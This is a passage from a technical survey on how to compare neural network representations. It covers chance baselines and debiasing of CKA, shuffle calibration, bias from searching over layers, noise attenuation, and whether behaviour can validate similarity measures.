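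### Layers with more neurons than inputs

Mean CCA is the most extreme case. Once a layer has as many independent neurons as there are inputs, a linear map can turn its activations into any other such table. Kornblith and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Let $X$ and $Y$ have $n$ linearly independent rows and $p\ge n$ columns. Add $p-n$ rows to each table to make two invertible square matrices, $X'$ and $Y'$, and set $A=X'^{-1}Y'$. Then $A$ is invertible and $XA=Y$. For any third network $Z$, a measure $s$ that ignores invertible linear maps must give

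$$s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$$

$X$ could come from a trained network and $Y$ from a random number generator, and the measure would still rate them as equally similar to $Z$. (Centring uses up one degree of freedom, so for centred activations $n-1$ neurons are enough.)

In this regime, mean CCA depends only on width. If $p$ is the smaller of the two widths, $n-1$ of the $p$ correlations equal 1 and the others are 0, so their mean is $(n-1)/p$. With 1,000 inputs, two layers of 1,000 neurons score 0.999 and two layers of 2,000 neurons score 0.50, whatever the networks have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* shows the same pattern in simulations with unrelated random tables. Mean CCA peaks where the width is close to the number of inputs and then falls, while PWCCA rises towards its maximum. SVCCA hardly changes with width in these simulations because it first reduces both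 tables to a small, fixed number of dimensions.

Researchers can easily end up with fewer inputs than neurons. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have more neurons in a layer than there are images in the training set. They computed their layer comparisons on the whole training set because CCA-based methods are sensitive to the number of inputs.

### What unrelated networks score

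The problem is milder when there are more inputs than neurons, but it still affects several measures. A measure's null baseline is its average score when we pair the two networks' inputs at random, for example by comparing row 5 of $X$ with row 812 of $Y$. Random pairing destroys any agreement about particular inputs, so the baseline should ideally be zero.

For mKNN, the baseline is $k/(n-1)$, because after random pairing, an input's neighbours in the second network are a random set of $k$ out of the other $n-1$ inputs. With 1,024 inputs and $k=10$, this is 0.0098. The baseline is the same for every pair of networks, so it cannot change how mKNN ranks them.

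For CKA, shuffle the inputs in the centred matrix $L$ and average over all shuffles. Every diagonal entry becomes $\operatorname{Tr}L/n$, and all other entries take one common value. The rows of a centred matrix add up to zero, so that value must be $-\operatorname{Tr}L/(n(n-1))$. The inner product of $K$ with this averaged matrix is $\operatorname{Tr}K\operatorname{Tr}L/(n-1)$. Dividing by the two norms gives the baseline stated in *From Plato to Aristotle*:

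$$\text{expected CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_X\,\text{PR}_Y}}{n-1},\qquad \text{PR}_X=\frac{(\operatorname{Tr}K)^2}{\lVert K\rVert_F^2}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is proportional to the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. The participation ratio (PR), or effective dimension, is 50 if a layer's activations vary equally along 50 directions and close to 1 if nearly all the variance lies along one direction, regardless of how many neurons the layer has.

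With 1,024 inputs, the CKA baseline is 0.049 for two layers with an effective dimension of 50 and 0.196 for two layers with an effective dimension of 200. One unrelated pair can therefore outrank another only because its activations spread over more directions.

Other measures differ widely in how they respond to random pairing. The table gives their average scores for two unrelated layers with 1,024 inputs, when each layer has 50 or 200 equally strong directions. (The values for Procrustes and mean CCA are approximations from random-matrix theory.)

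| Measure | 50 directions | 200 directions |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0 | 0 |
| mKNN, $k=10$ | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| Linear CKA | 0.049 | 0.196 |
| Linear predictivity ($R^2$), same inputs for fit and test | 0.049 | 0.196 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Mean CCA | 0.19 | 0.38 |

RSA has a baseline of zero because averaging over shuffles makes all the distances equal, and a correlation subtracts their average.

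The measures diverge further when some directions are much stronger than others, because CKA depends on the effective dimension, while $R^2$ and CCA give every independent neuron full weight. For two layers of 768 neurons with an effective dimension of 50, CKA's baseline is still 0.049, but that of $R^2$ is 768/1,023, or 0.75. Testing the regression on new inputs avoids this high baseline. CCA with squared correlations has a baseline of the larger width divided by $n-1$, so a wide layer scores high with any other layer. This may be partly why mean CCA did worse than guessing in the layer-matching test.

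Real similarity does not make the bias go away. Suppose that with unlimited inputs a pair would have a CKA of $c$, and that both layers have the same effective dimension. If $b$ is the null baseline, the score from a limited number of inputs is roughly

$$b+(1-b)\,c$$

A pair with $c=0.25$ and an effective dimension of 50 scores about 0.29. A pair with $c=0.15$ and an effective dimension of 200 ranks higher, at about 0.32, although its networks have less in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that, for random data with a shared signal, CKA tends to 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed, however weak the signal is.

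The bias also shows up in trained networks. The same paper compared image models of different widths from two families on 1,024 images. Within each family, the models had the same architecture, objective and training data. The 95th percentile of CKA under random pairing rose with the combined width of the two layers (correlation 0.88). Width is only a proxy for effective dimension, which can be low even in a wide layer.

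### Removing the diagonal from CKA

CKA's baseline comes from the diagonals of $K$ and $L$, which contain the inner product of each input's representation with itself. These entries are never negative, and shuffling the inputs only moves them along the diagonal, so diagonal entries of $K$ are always paired with diagonal entries of $L$. They don't measure whether the networks agree on which inputs are alike.

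Debiased CKA leaves them out. It sets the diagonal of each uncentred matrix to zero and then centres the remaining entries with slightly different divisors:

$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_l K_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_l K_{lj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{l,m}K_{lm}\qquad(i\ne j)$$

The score is the cosine between $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$, both with zeros on the diagonal, and it can be negative. Under random pairing of the inputs, its mean is exactly zero for every pair of layers, and its standard deviation is 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs.

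Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested the correction on random numbers. They compared a table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with others that had the same number of rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose with the number of columns, while debiased CKA stayed at zero. For independent random data, they cite the approximation

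$$\text{CKA}\approx\sqrt{\frac{p}{p+n+1}}\,\sqrt{\frac{q}{q+n+1}}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the widths of the two tables. In their experiment this gives 0.07 for 10 columns and 0.71 for 250,000. To bring the score close to 1, both tables would have to be much wider than the number of inputs.

Brain recordings are especially vulnerable because experiments are expensive and yield few inputs. Murphy and colleagues used brain scans of three people who had each seen 720 images, each from a different category, and compared several brain regions with the layers of two image classifiers. The primary visual cortex had about 1,000 measurement points on average, while a face-selective region in the left hemisphere had about 110. By the formula above, random data with the first region's dimensions would score about twice as high as random data with the second's.

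In every region and layer, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the real data than for data with the images shuffled. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled data and small but positive for the real data in some regions. Only debiased CKA reproduced the established finding that early visual regions best match early layers and later regions best match later layers. On magnetic recordings of brain activity, ordinary CKA again indicated some similarity, but debiased CKA indicated none. So debiasing alone can change how layers rank by similarity to a brain region.

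Debiasing brings CKA closer to the value it would have with unlimited inputs, but it does not change how CKA weights strong and weak directions, so the disagreements with Procrustes caused by that weighting remain. The study of models for scientific text used a bias-corrected CKA, so the high agreement it found between CKA and both RSA and Procrustes does not depend on a bias in CKA.

### Calibrating any measure by shuffling

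Most measures have no formula like the one for debiased CKA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* instead estimates the effect of chance directly, by shuffling the inputs of one network. The procedure for a single pair of layers is:

1. Compute the observed score $s$.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$ and compute the score again. Do this 200 times.
3. Put all 201 scores in order and take the 191st as the threshold $\tau$. About 5 percent of the scores are higher.
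4. Rescale the observed score:

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1.

A perfect match still scores 1, and any score that random pairing often produces becomes 0. The shuffles also give a p-value, which is the share of the 201 scores (200 shuffled and one observed) that are at least as high as the observed score. It cannot be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005.

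The CKA threshold differs from pair to pair, so calibration can change the ranking. For example, a raw CKA of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.26, while a raw CKA of 0.35 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.19, so the two pairs swap places. The mKNN threshold is almost the same for all pairs, so calibration hardly changes their order.

The researchers tested the procedure on unrelated random tables with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 columns. Raw scores rose with the ratio of columns to inputs for most measures, but calibrated scores stayed at zero for all of them, even with heavy-tailed data. The procedure wrongly reported a similarity in at most 5 percent of cases. When the researchers added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. In another test, they added increasing noise to a fixed signal. Raw scores stayed around 0.4 to 0.6 even when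 the signal was no longer detectable, but calibrated scores fell to nearly zero.

With 1,024 inputs, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA, with or without a shared signal, as we would expect from the formula for the bias. If a raw score is $b+(1-b)c$, subtracting $b$ and dividing by $1-b$ gives $c$. With this many inputs, the threshold $\tau$ is only slightly above $b$.

The paper also tested an estimator that Chun and colleagues proposed in 2025 for data with few inputs and few recorded neurons. Its estimates stayed near the maximum whenever there was a signal and fluctuated widely around zero when there was none. However, the estimator corrects for dependence between columns, and the simulated columns were independent, so this was not a fair test of it.

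For ranking pairs by CKA, debiasing has two practical advantages over calibration. It needs no shuffles, and it avoids the ties that calibration creates by setting all weak scores to zero. But calibration works for any measure with a known maximum, and it can also correct for a search over layers.

Both methods remove only the similarity that random pairing can produce. Calibration also assumes that any input could be swapped with any other. If the inputs come in groups, such as several frames from each video, researchers have to shuffle whole groups or shuffle within them.

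### Searching for the best-matching layers

Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 10 layers each give 100 comparisons, and networks with 25 and 40 layers give 1,000. The highest of 100 independent, normally distributed scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. For 1,000 scores it is 3.2. Deeper networks therefore get higher scores even when nothing matches. More generally, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that the expected maximum of $M$ chance scores with mean $\mu$ is at most

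$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\sigma$ limits how far the scores stray above the mean. The bound holds even if the scores are not independent. Neighbouring layers are usually alike, which makes the inflation smaller than for independent scores.

With many inputs, this effect is small. For debiased CKA on 1,024 inputs, going from 100 to 1,000 comparisons adds about 0.7 standard deviations, or 0.001, to the highest score. On 100 inputs, it adds about 0.01. Differences between the layers' baselines can matter much more. Suppose all layers of one network have an effective dimension of 50, and a deeper network also has one layer with 200. When each is compared with an unrelated network whose layers all have 50, the highest CKA baseline is 0.049 for the first network and 0.098 for the deeper one. The highest mKNN baseline is 0.0098 for both.

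To calibrate the highest score across layer pairs, each shuffle applies the same new order of inputs to all layers of one network, recomputes all the layer comparisons and keeps the highest score. These maxima then replace the shuffled scores in the procedure above. In simulations with 2 to 128 layers per network, this method removed the inflation, while calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum did not.

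*From Plato to Aristotle* raises a serious objection to using this correction with CKA. The threshold depends on the layer pair with the highest baseline, which need not be the pair with the highest observed score. For example, two layers might have a CKA of 0.40 and a baseline of 0.05. On their own, they would get a calibrated score of about 0.37. If the search also includes a pair with a CKA of 0.25 and a baseline of 0.20, the threshold rises to about 0.20 and the calibrated score drops to 0.25, although the best-matching layers have not changed.

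In four families of language models, the threshold followed the highest baseline. The researchers could forecast the threshold from the activations of single models, before comparing any two. For the Pythia family, they combined these forecasts with the raw scores to predict which of two model pairs would rank higher after calibration. This was enough to predict the order in 352 of 357 cases, and all 352 predictions were correct. A ranking by calibrated maximum CKA therefore partly reflects the effective dimension of layers that may be unrelated to the best match. This also complicates published claims about similarity and model size. Debiased CKA largely avoids the problem because its baseline is zero for every layer pair.

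### How noise lowers the agreement between measures

Even without any bias, scores vary with the choice of inputs. This noise makes two measures look less alike than they are. Treat each pair's score as a true value plus an independent error, and define a measure's reliability as the share of the variance in its scores that comes from the true values. The errors add to the variance of each measure but not to the covariance between them, so

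$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_1\,\text{rel}_2}$$

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 and would rank the pairs identically with unlimited inputs, the observed correlation is only $\sqrt{0.42}$, or about 0.65. Conversely, dividing an observed correlation by this factor estimates the true one. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlations and approximate for rank correlations.)

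Researchers can estimate a measure's reliability by splitting the inputs in half, scoring all network pairs on each half and correlating the two sets of scores. If that correlation is $r$, the reliability for the full set is about $2r/(1+r)$. The scores should be free of bias from effective dimension, since that bias repeats in both halves and would be mistaken for reliable signal. For mKNN, $k$ has to shrink with the number of inputs, or the scores on each half will reflect similarity at a coarser scale.

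Two measures computed on the same inputs do not have independent errors. An unusual set of images can push both scores for a pair in the same direction, which raises the observed correlation between the measures. Computing each measure on a different half of the inputs avoids this.

In Khaous and Wisniewski's speech models, rankings from different sets of 14 English vowels have a correlation of 0.838, while the RSA and Procrustes rankings have a correlation of 0.635. As a rough estimate, if both measures had a reliability of 0.838, correcting for noise would raise the second correlation to about 0.76. The true reliability could be lower, because random sets of 14 out of 28 vowels overlap, or higher, because the comparison of RSA with Procrustes used all 28. Noise from the choice of vowels probably explains some, but not all, of the disagreement between the two measures.

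Noise in the training data has a different effect, because it changes the networks themselves. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy samples of the same task. They measured how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts distances in the other. For two-layer linear networks, they derived the correlation $\rho$ between what two such networks learn:

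$$\rho=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR}+1/(\alpha-1)} & \alpha>1\\[2ex]\dfrac{\alpha\,\text{SNR}}{\text{SNR}+1/(1-\alpha)} & \alpha<1\end{cases}$$

SNR is the ratio of signal to noise in the training data, and $\alpha$ is the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. With an SNR of 10, $\rho$ is 0.42 at $\alpha=0.5$, falls to zero as $\alpha$ approaches 1, then rises to 0.91 at $\alpha=2$. Near $\alpha=1$, the network can only just fit every training example, noise included, so two networks trained on different noise have little in common. The derivation makes simplifying assumptions, but simulations matched it, and Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks and on real images.

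This variation is a real difference between the trained networks, so more evaluation inputs cannot remove it. It is part of the true scores if the goal is to rank particular networks, but it is an error if the goal is to rank training methods, and reducing that error requires several training runs per method.

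## Can behaviour show which ranking to trust?

Behaviour can settle some disagreements between measures. If altering a network's activations makes its answers much worse but barely changes a measure's score, we have a reason not to trust that measure's ranking. It is harder to judge a measure whose score changes a lot when the answers barely change, because two networks can give the same answers while their activations differ greatly.

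### When a disagreement counts against a measure

Disagreement alone is not evidence against either of two measures. It counts against a measure's validity when the measure does one of the following in a use where it matters:

- It hardly responds to a change that alters what the network does.
- It responds strongly to a change that leaves what the network does intact.

Ding and colleagues borrow two terms from statistical testing. They call a measure sensitive if it responds to important changes, and specific if it doesn't respond to unimportant ones.

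The intended use matters because a change can be important for one purpose and harmless for another. Mean CCA, for example, ignores stretches, which makes it a poor guide to search results but not to what an unrestricted linear readout can extract.

Applying the criterion also requires a way to measure what a network does. Ding and colleagues used probe accuracy and out-of-distribution accuracy. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations of a single layer, and its accuracy indicates how much usable information about a task the layer contains. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the whole network's accuracy on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

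### Two early tests on BERT

These tests date from 2021, and the main ones use BERT, a language model from 2018. The BERT base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons each.

The specificity test assumes that two BERT models trained from different random seeds are essentially the same. A good measure should therefore place layer 7 of model A close to layer 7 of model B, and further from distant layers of model A. PWCCA fails this test because, averaged over five pairs of models, it places layer 7 of A further from layer 7 of B than from any other layer of A. CKA places layer 7 of A closer to layer 7 of B than to layers 4 and 10 of A. Procrustes is less specific than CKA and separates layers only when they are four or five apart.

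For the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. As they deleted more, the accuracy of probes trained to tell positive from negative film reviews fell from 80 percent towards the chance level of 50 percent. They counted a measure as detecting a deletion once its distance between the altered and intact layers exceeded its distance between models with different seeds.

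| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Components left, out of 768 | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

CKA detects the damage only after the probe has lost 17 of its 30 percentage points above chance, because CKA gives heavy weight to strong directions. Procrustes also detects the damage late, after the probe has lost a third of its advantage over chance.

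This means CKA is not a valid test of whether a compressed copy of a model has kept the original's information. The evidence is weaker for separately trained models, because training doesn't normally produce two networks that differ only in their smallest components.

### Do larger distances go with larger differences in accuracy?

Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with rank correlations. For a given set of representations, the procedure is:

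1. Take the representation with the highest accuracy as the reference.
2. For every other representation, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
3. Compute the Spearman correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

The reference model has to be accurate because two poor models can have the same accuracy and make entirely different mistakes. A measure that put them far apart would be right, but the procedure would count that distance as an error.

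The table gives the main results. In QNLI, a model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. SST-2 is the film-review task. HANS contains pairs of sentences that share their words, but the first does not imply the second.

| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and seed | Probe on QNLI | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT layer and seed | Probe on SST-2 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
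| Deleted components and seed | Probe on SST-2 | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Image model layer and seed | Probe on CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Image model layer and seed | Probe on house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
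| Image model seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

(PWCCA has no scores for the image models because their layers had more neurons than there were inputs.)

Each measure scores highest on at least one test. CKA does best when the layer varies, and PWCCA does best when researchers delete components or change the fine-tuning seed. Procrustes rarely scores highest but is usually close to the best measure, and it has the highest average on the language tasks, at 0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA.

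That average depends on the choice of tasks. Without the two rows in which the BERT layer varies, the averages are 0.431 for Procrustes, 0.418 for PWCCA and 0.391 for CKA, so CKA drops from second place to last. The high correlations in those two rows are also easy to achieve, because depth affects probe accuracy strongly and the seed affects it only weakly. A measure that responded only to depth would score well.

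The HANS result undermines the specificity test. The 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. They performed similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. The seed changed the models' behaviour, and PWCCA tracked that change best, with statistically clear differences between the three measures in most layers. So part of PWCCA's strong response to the seed, which looked like a fault in the earlier test, reflects real differences in behaviour. All three measures detected these differences using only activations on ordinary sentences.

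On three of the tasks, no measure is of much use. The highest correlation for antonyms is 0.243, and for numerical reasoning and corrupted images all the correlations are close to zero. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy varied too little between these models, or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one. Alternatively, the behaviour may depend on how the networks process unusual inputs, which their activations on ordinary inputs may not reveal.

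Later studies support Procrustes, but not decisively. In one cited in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, researchers deleted neurons from image classifiers, and Procrustes and CKA tracked the loss of function better than CCA measures did. In another, a topological measure called RTD tracked differences between models more closely than CKA did.

### Nineteen vision models

Accuracy is a coarse description of behaviour. Two models that each classify 80 percent of images correctly may make their errors on different images, in which case exactly one of them is right on up to 40 percent of the images. Bo and colleagues therefore compared individual decisions. For 19 vision models and 20 image datasets, they trained a linear readout on each model's activations and used nine behavioural measures to score how similar two models' decisions were. Some measures compare the probabilities the models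 assign to each category, some compare which categories they confuse, and others compare which images they get right.

The behavioural measures ranked the pairs of models more consistently than the representational ones, with an average correlation of 0.85 between behavioural measures and 0.58 between representational measures. Bo and colleagues take this consistency as a reason to treat behaviour as the standard.

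Some of the consistency is built in, however. Five of the nine behavioural measures start from the same list of right and wrong answers. Two of these are the number of images $h$ on which exactly one of the models is right, and an agreement score $s$, the share of matching results minus the share of differing results. With $n$ images,

$$s=1-\frac{2h}{n}$$

so these two always rank the pairs identically once we reverse the direction of $h$. A set of representational measures with as much overlap would also agree more.

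Bo and colleagues then correlated each representational measure with the average of the behavioural measures. Procrustes had the highest correlation, at 0.70, followed by CKA at 0.66, RSA at 0.53, linear predictivity at 0.30 and CCA at 0.22.

One likely reason linear predictivity and CCA don't best track the decisions of an unrestricted linear readout is that they are too permissive. Bo and colleagues note that a trained network's activations can predict those of an untrained one well, which gives the pair a high score even though the two behave very differently. We might have expected these two measures to do best because such a readout can undo any invertible linear map.

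In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi reply that the result depends on the pool of models. The pool includes networks with random weights and poor performance, which in their view favours measures such as CKA and RSA that respond strongly to random differences between networks. They predict the opposite order among networks that all perform a hard task well, because CKA and RSA would still respond to differences that are irrelevant to the task, such as extra copies of a neuron, while ridge regression can discount them. They leave testing this prediction to future work.

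We can estimate how much the untrained networks might contribute. Bo and colleagues included random versions of four architectures. If there was one of each, the pool had 15 trained and 4 untrained models, and 60 of the 171 pairs were mixed. Suppose a representational measure separates mixed pairs from the others by $d_1$ standard deviations, a behavioural measure separates them by $d_2$, and the two are otherwise unrelated. With $q=60/171$, their correlation is

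$$r=\frac{q(1-q)\,d_1d_2}{\sqrt{1+q(1-q)\,d_1^2}\,\sqrt{1+q(1-q)\,d_2^2}}$$

Bo and colleagues report the separation for three of the representational measures. The weakest behavioural measure had a separation of 1.68, so the table also shows what a stronger separation of 3 would give.

| Measure | Separation $d_1$ | Expected $r$ if $d_2=1.68$ | Expected $r$ if $d_2=3$ | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
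| Procrustes | 3.73 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CCA | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The contrast between trained and untrained networks alone could produce most of the gap between Procrustes and the other two measures. This calculation is rough, because it assumes equal spread in both groups and uses averages over datasets. It means that Bo and colleagues' result is weak evidence for choosing Procrustes or CKA to compare well-trained networks, but it doesn't show that Yamins and Nayebi are right about those networks.

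The behavioural standard also conflicts with another common test of measures, which is whether they group models by architecture. In this study, soft matching was best at separating convolutional networks from Transformers, with an average d′ of 1.61, while the best behavioural measure reached only 0.61. Judging measures by behaviour gives them little credit for separating architectures, but Wu and colleagues' test of model families rewards it.

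### No measure wins on every test

The broadest attempt to find a generally good measure is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), which tested 24 measures on models of text, images and graphs. Two of its six tests compare similarity with the models' predictions. The other four check whether a measure can detect a known difference, for example whether a model learned from correct or random labels. No measure was best throughout. Over all six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for graph models, so its success on language models gives little reason to prefer it for graphs. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tests newer measures on the same benchmark, still describes their performance as very task-dependent.

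### Changing CKA without changing the answers

Another way to test a measure is to take one network and try to change the measure's score without changing the network's behaviour, as Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023) did for CKA in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*.

They began with an image classifier with 85.9 percent test accuracy and computed the CKA between every pair of its layers. They then continued training it both to reproduce its original outputs and to match a chosen pattern of CKA scores.

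| Target for linear CKA | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| High between the first and last layers | 85.4% |
| High between all layers | 85.5% |
| Low between all layers | 85.4% |

Researchers could make the table of CKA scores look like a Christmas tree, a carrot or a sword while the network's accuracy stayed between 85.3 and 85.7 percent. CKA with a Gaussian kernel was almost as easy to manipulate, although lowering all its scores reduced accuracy by 1.6 percentage points.

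The method also removed a pattern that other researchers had used to describe large networks. In very wide or deep networks, many later layers have high CKA with each other, which appears as a block in the table of scores. Davari and colleagues trained wide networks to match the table of a thin one, and the block disappeared. Accuracy changed by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, rising in one of the three networks.

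These experiments show that accuracy does not determine CKA. They are less conclusive about behaviour as a whole, because models with nearly equal accuracy can still give different outputs on individual images or on unusual ones. Training to reproduce the original outputs makes large differences less likely on ordinary images.

Davari and colleagues also explain mathematically how CKA can change so much. Split the inputs into two groups and shift the activations of one group by the same amount in some direction. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to that direction, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. As the shift grows, the CKA between the original and the shifted activations approaches

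$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert\bar x_S\rVert^2}{\text{mean of }\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{\text{PR}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs in group $S$, $\bar x_S$ is that group's average activation after centring, and PR is the participation ratio of the original activations. When the shift is very large, the inner products in the shifted copy reflect little more than which group each input belongs to, so CKA measures only how visible that division was in the original.

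In the extreme case, $S$ is a single input. With 10,000 inputs, a participation ratio of 50 and an input at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is below 0.001, even though the other 9,999 inputs haven't moved relative to each other.

A single input has to move very far to have this effect. In the example, CKA falls to about 0.7 only when the input moves about 38 times the typical distance from the centre, assuming it moves in a direction the layer doesn't otherwise use. But such outliers do occur. Davari and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, who traced the blocks of high CKA in large networks to a few dominant inputs.

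A larger group can be shifted a much shorter distance to have the same effect. The next table uses the same example but shifts a random tenth of the inputs. Distances are relative to an input's typical distance from the centre.

| Size of the shift | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Procrustes also responds to the shift, but more slowly. mKNN with Euclidean distances levels off at about 0.82 for large shifts, because most inputs lose only the neighbours that moved away. None of these measures responds only to changes in the output, so the problem is not limited to CKA.

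Davari and colleagues tested a similar shift on real activations. Using 10,000 training images, they moved some of the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer without crossing the boundaries between categories. CKA fell almost to zero, but a single linear classifier still sorted both the original and the shifted activations with over 90 percent accuracy. The same kind of shift appeared, without being deliberately introduced, in the network they had trained to have high CKA between all layers. There, the activations for a group of images from one category had moved away from the rest.

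CKA can also be high between networks with very different features. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained classifier with an untrained one and with one that had memorised random labels. CKA was high between their early layers, but the filters looked completely different, and probes showed that the layers' features were not equally useful. This is a failure of sensitivity for anyone who takes a high CKA to mean that two networks have learned equally useful features.

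The low scores after a shift are harder to call failures. The activations did move, and someone who wants to know whether two layers arrange their inputs in the same way should want a measure to register that. But it would be wrong to conclude from these scores that the networks give different answers. Davari and colleagues say they don't want to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, since many applications may never encounter these changes. They recommend using several measures and relating each result to the kind of similarity that measure captures.

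### The same function with different internals

If networks with the same behaviour always had the same internal geometry, any low score between them would be an error. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that this is far from true. They study two-layer linear networks, which multiply an input $x$ by the weights $W_1$ to get the hidden activations and then by $W_2$ to get the output:

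$$\hat y=W_2W_1x$$

The second layer's weights can compensate for any invertible linear change to the hidden activations, so the output stays the same. If the hidden layer has spare room, it can also carry information the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer cancels it or leaves it out. Braun and colleagues derive all the solutions and find that they allow almost any arrangement of the inputs in the hidden layer. In one example, a network solves its task perfectly while its hidden activations form the outline of an elephant.

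Braun and colleagues moved networks at random through the set of perfect solutions and compared them along the way using two common measures, linear predictivity and RSA. Linear predictivity was slightly higher on average between networks that computed the same function, but it depended much more on whether their hidden layers carried irrelevant information. A hidden layer with such information can predict one without it, but not the other way round. RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably even while both networks kept computing the same function.

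The output depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, so two networks with the same product give identical outputs for every possible input, including noisy and unfamiliar ones. No behavioural test can therefore detect a difference between their hidden layers.

Conversely, networks with identical hidden activations can give different answers if their later layers differ. This is consistent with Almudévar and Ortega's proof that representational similarity is sufficient, though not necessary, for functional similarity. Their proof concerns what the best possible readouts could extract, and a particular network may use the same information differently.

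Behaviour is therefore better evidence for some validity failures than for others. If probes trained in the same way on two layers reliably differ in accuracy, the layers must differ in something the probes use, so a measure that scores them as identical fails to detect that difference. A difference between two networks' outputs is weaker evidence, because it may arise after the layers we measured.

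Networks with identical outputs can still have different hidden layers, so a low similarity score may be correct. It counts as a failure only if the difference it measures is irrelevant to the question. The same problem affects model stitching, which connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) finds that a version of CKA can deviate markedly from the similarity found by stitching. This alone doesn't make CKA wrong, because stitching tests whether the later layers can use the activations, not whether the two layers have the same geometry.

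Bo and colleagues don't want a measure to give high similarity scores to networks that behave very differently. But they don't require it to reproduce the behavioural ranking exactly, because networks can produce similar answers through different internal processes.

### When matching behaviour does constrain the internals

Real networks don't arrive at their solutions at random, and some pressures on them may restore the link between function and representation. Braun and colleagues tested several candidates on linear networks. They found that robustness to noise in the weights constrains the hidden layer, while accuracy on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not, because those two depend only on the product of the weights.

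Take a network with one hidden pattern of strength $s$, which the second layer multiplies by $1/s$ to give an output of strength 1. Random errors in the first layer's weights matter more when the second layer amplifies them, and errors in the second layer's weights matter more when the hidden activations are large. Up to constants, the expected damage is

$$s^2+\frac{1}{s^2}$$

This is 2 at $s=1$ but about 100 at $s=0.1$. The two networks give the same answers when their weights are exact, but errors in the weights affect the network with the faint pattern far more.

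With several patterns, the most robust solution fixes the strength of each one and removes irrelevant information. Such solutions can differ only by a rotation or reflection of the hidden layer, because this changes neither the size of the activations nor that of the weights. Procrustes, linear CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances ignore these changes, so all three give a perfect score when two linear networks compute the same function and are both as robust as possible to noise in their weights.

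Keeping the weights as small as possible also fixes the hidden geometry up to a rotation or reflection, but this geometry can differ from the one the other constraint gives. The two match if the inputs vary equally in every direction. Otherwise, two networks that compute the same function can have an imperfect RSA score, even though each has the only geometry its constraint allows.

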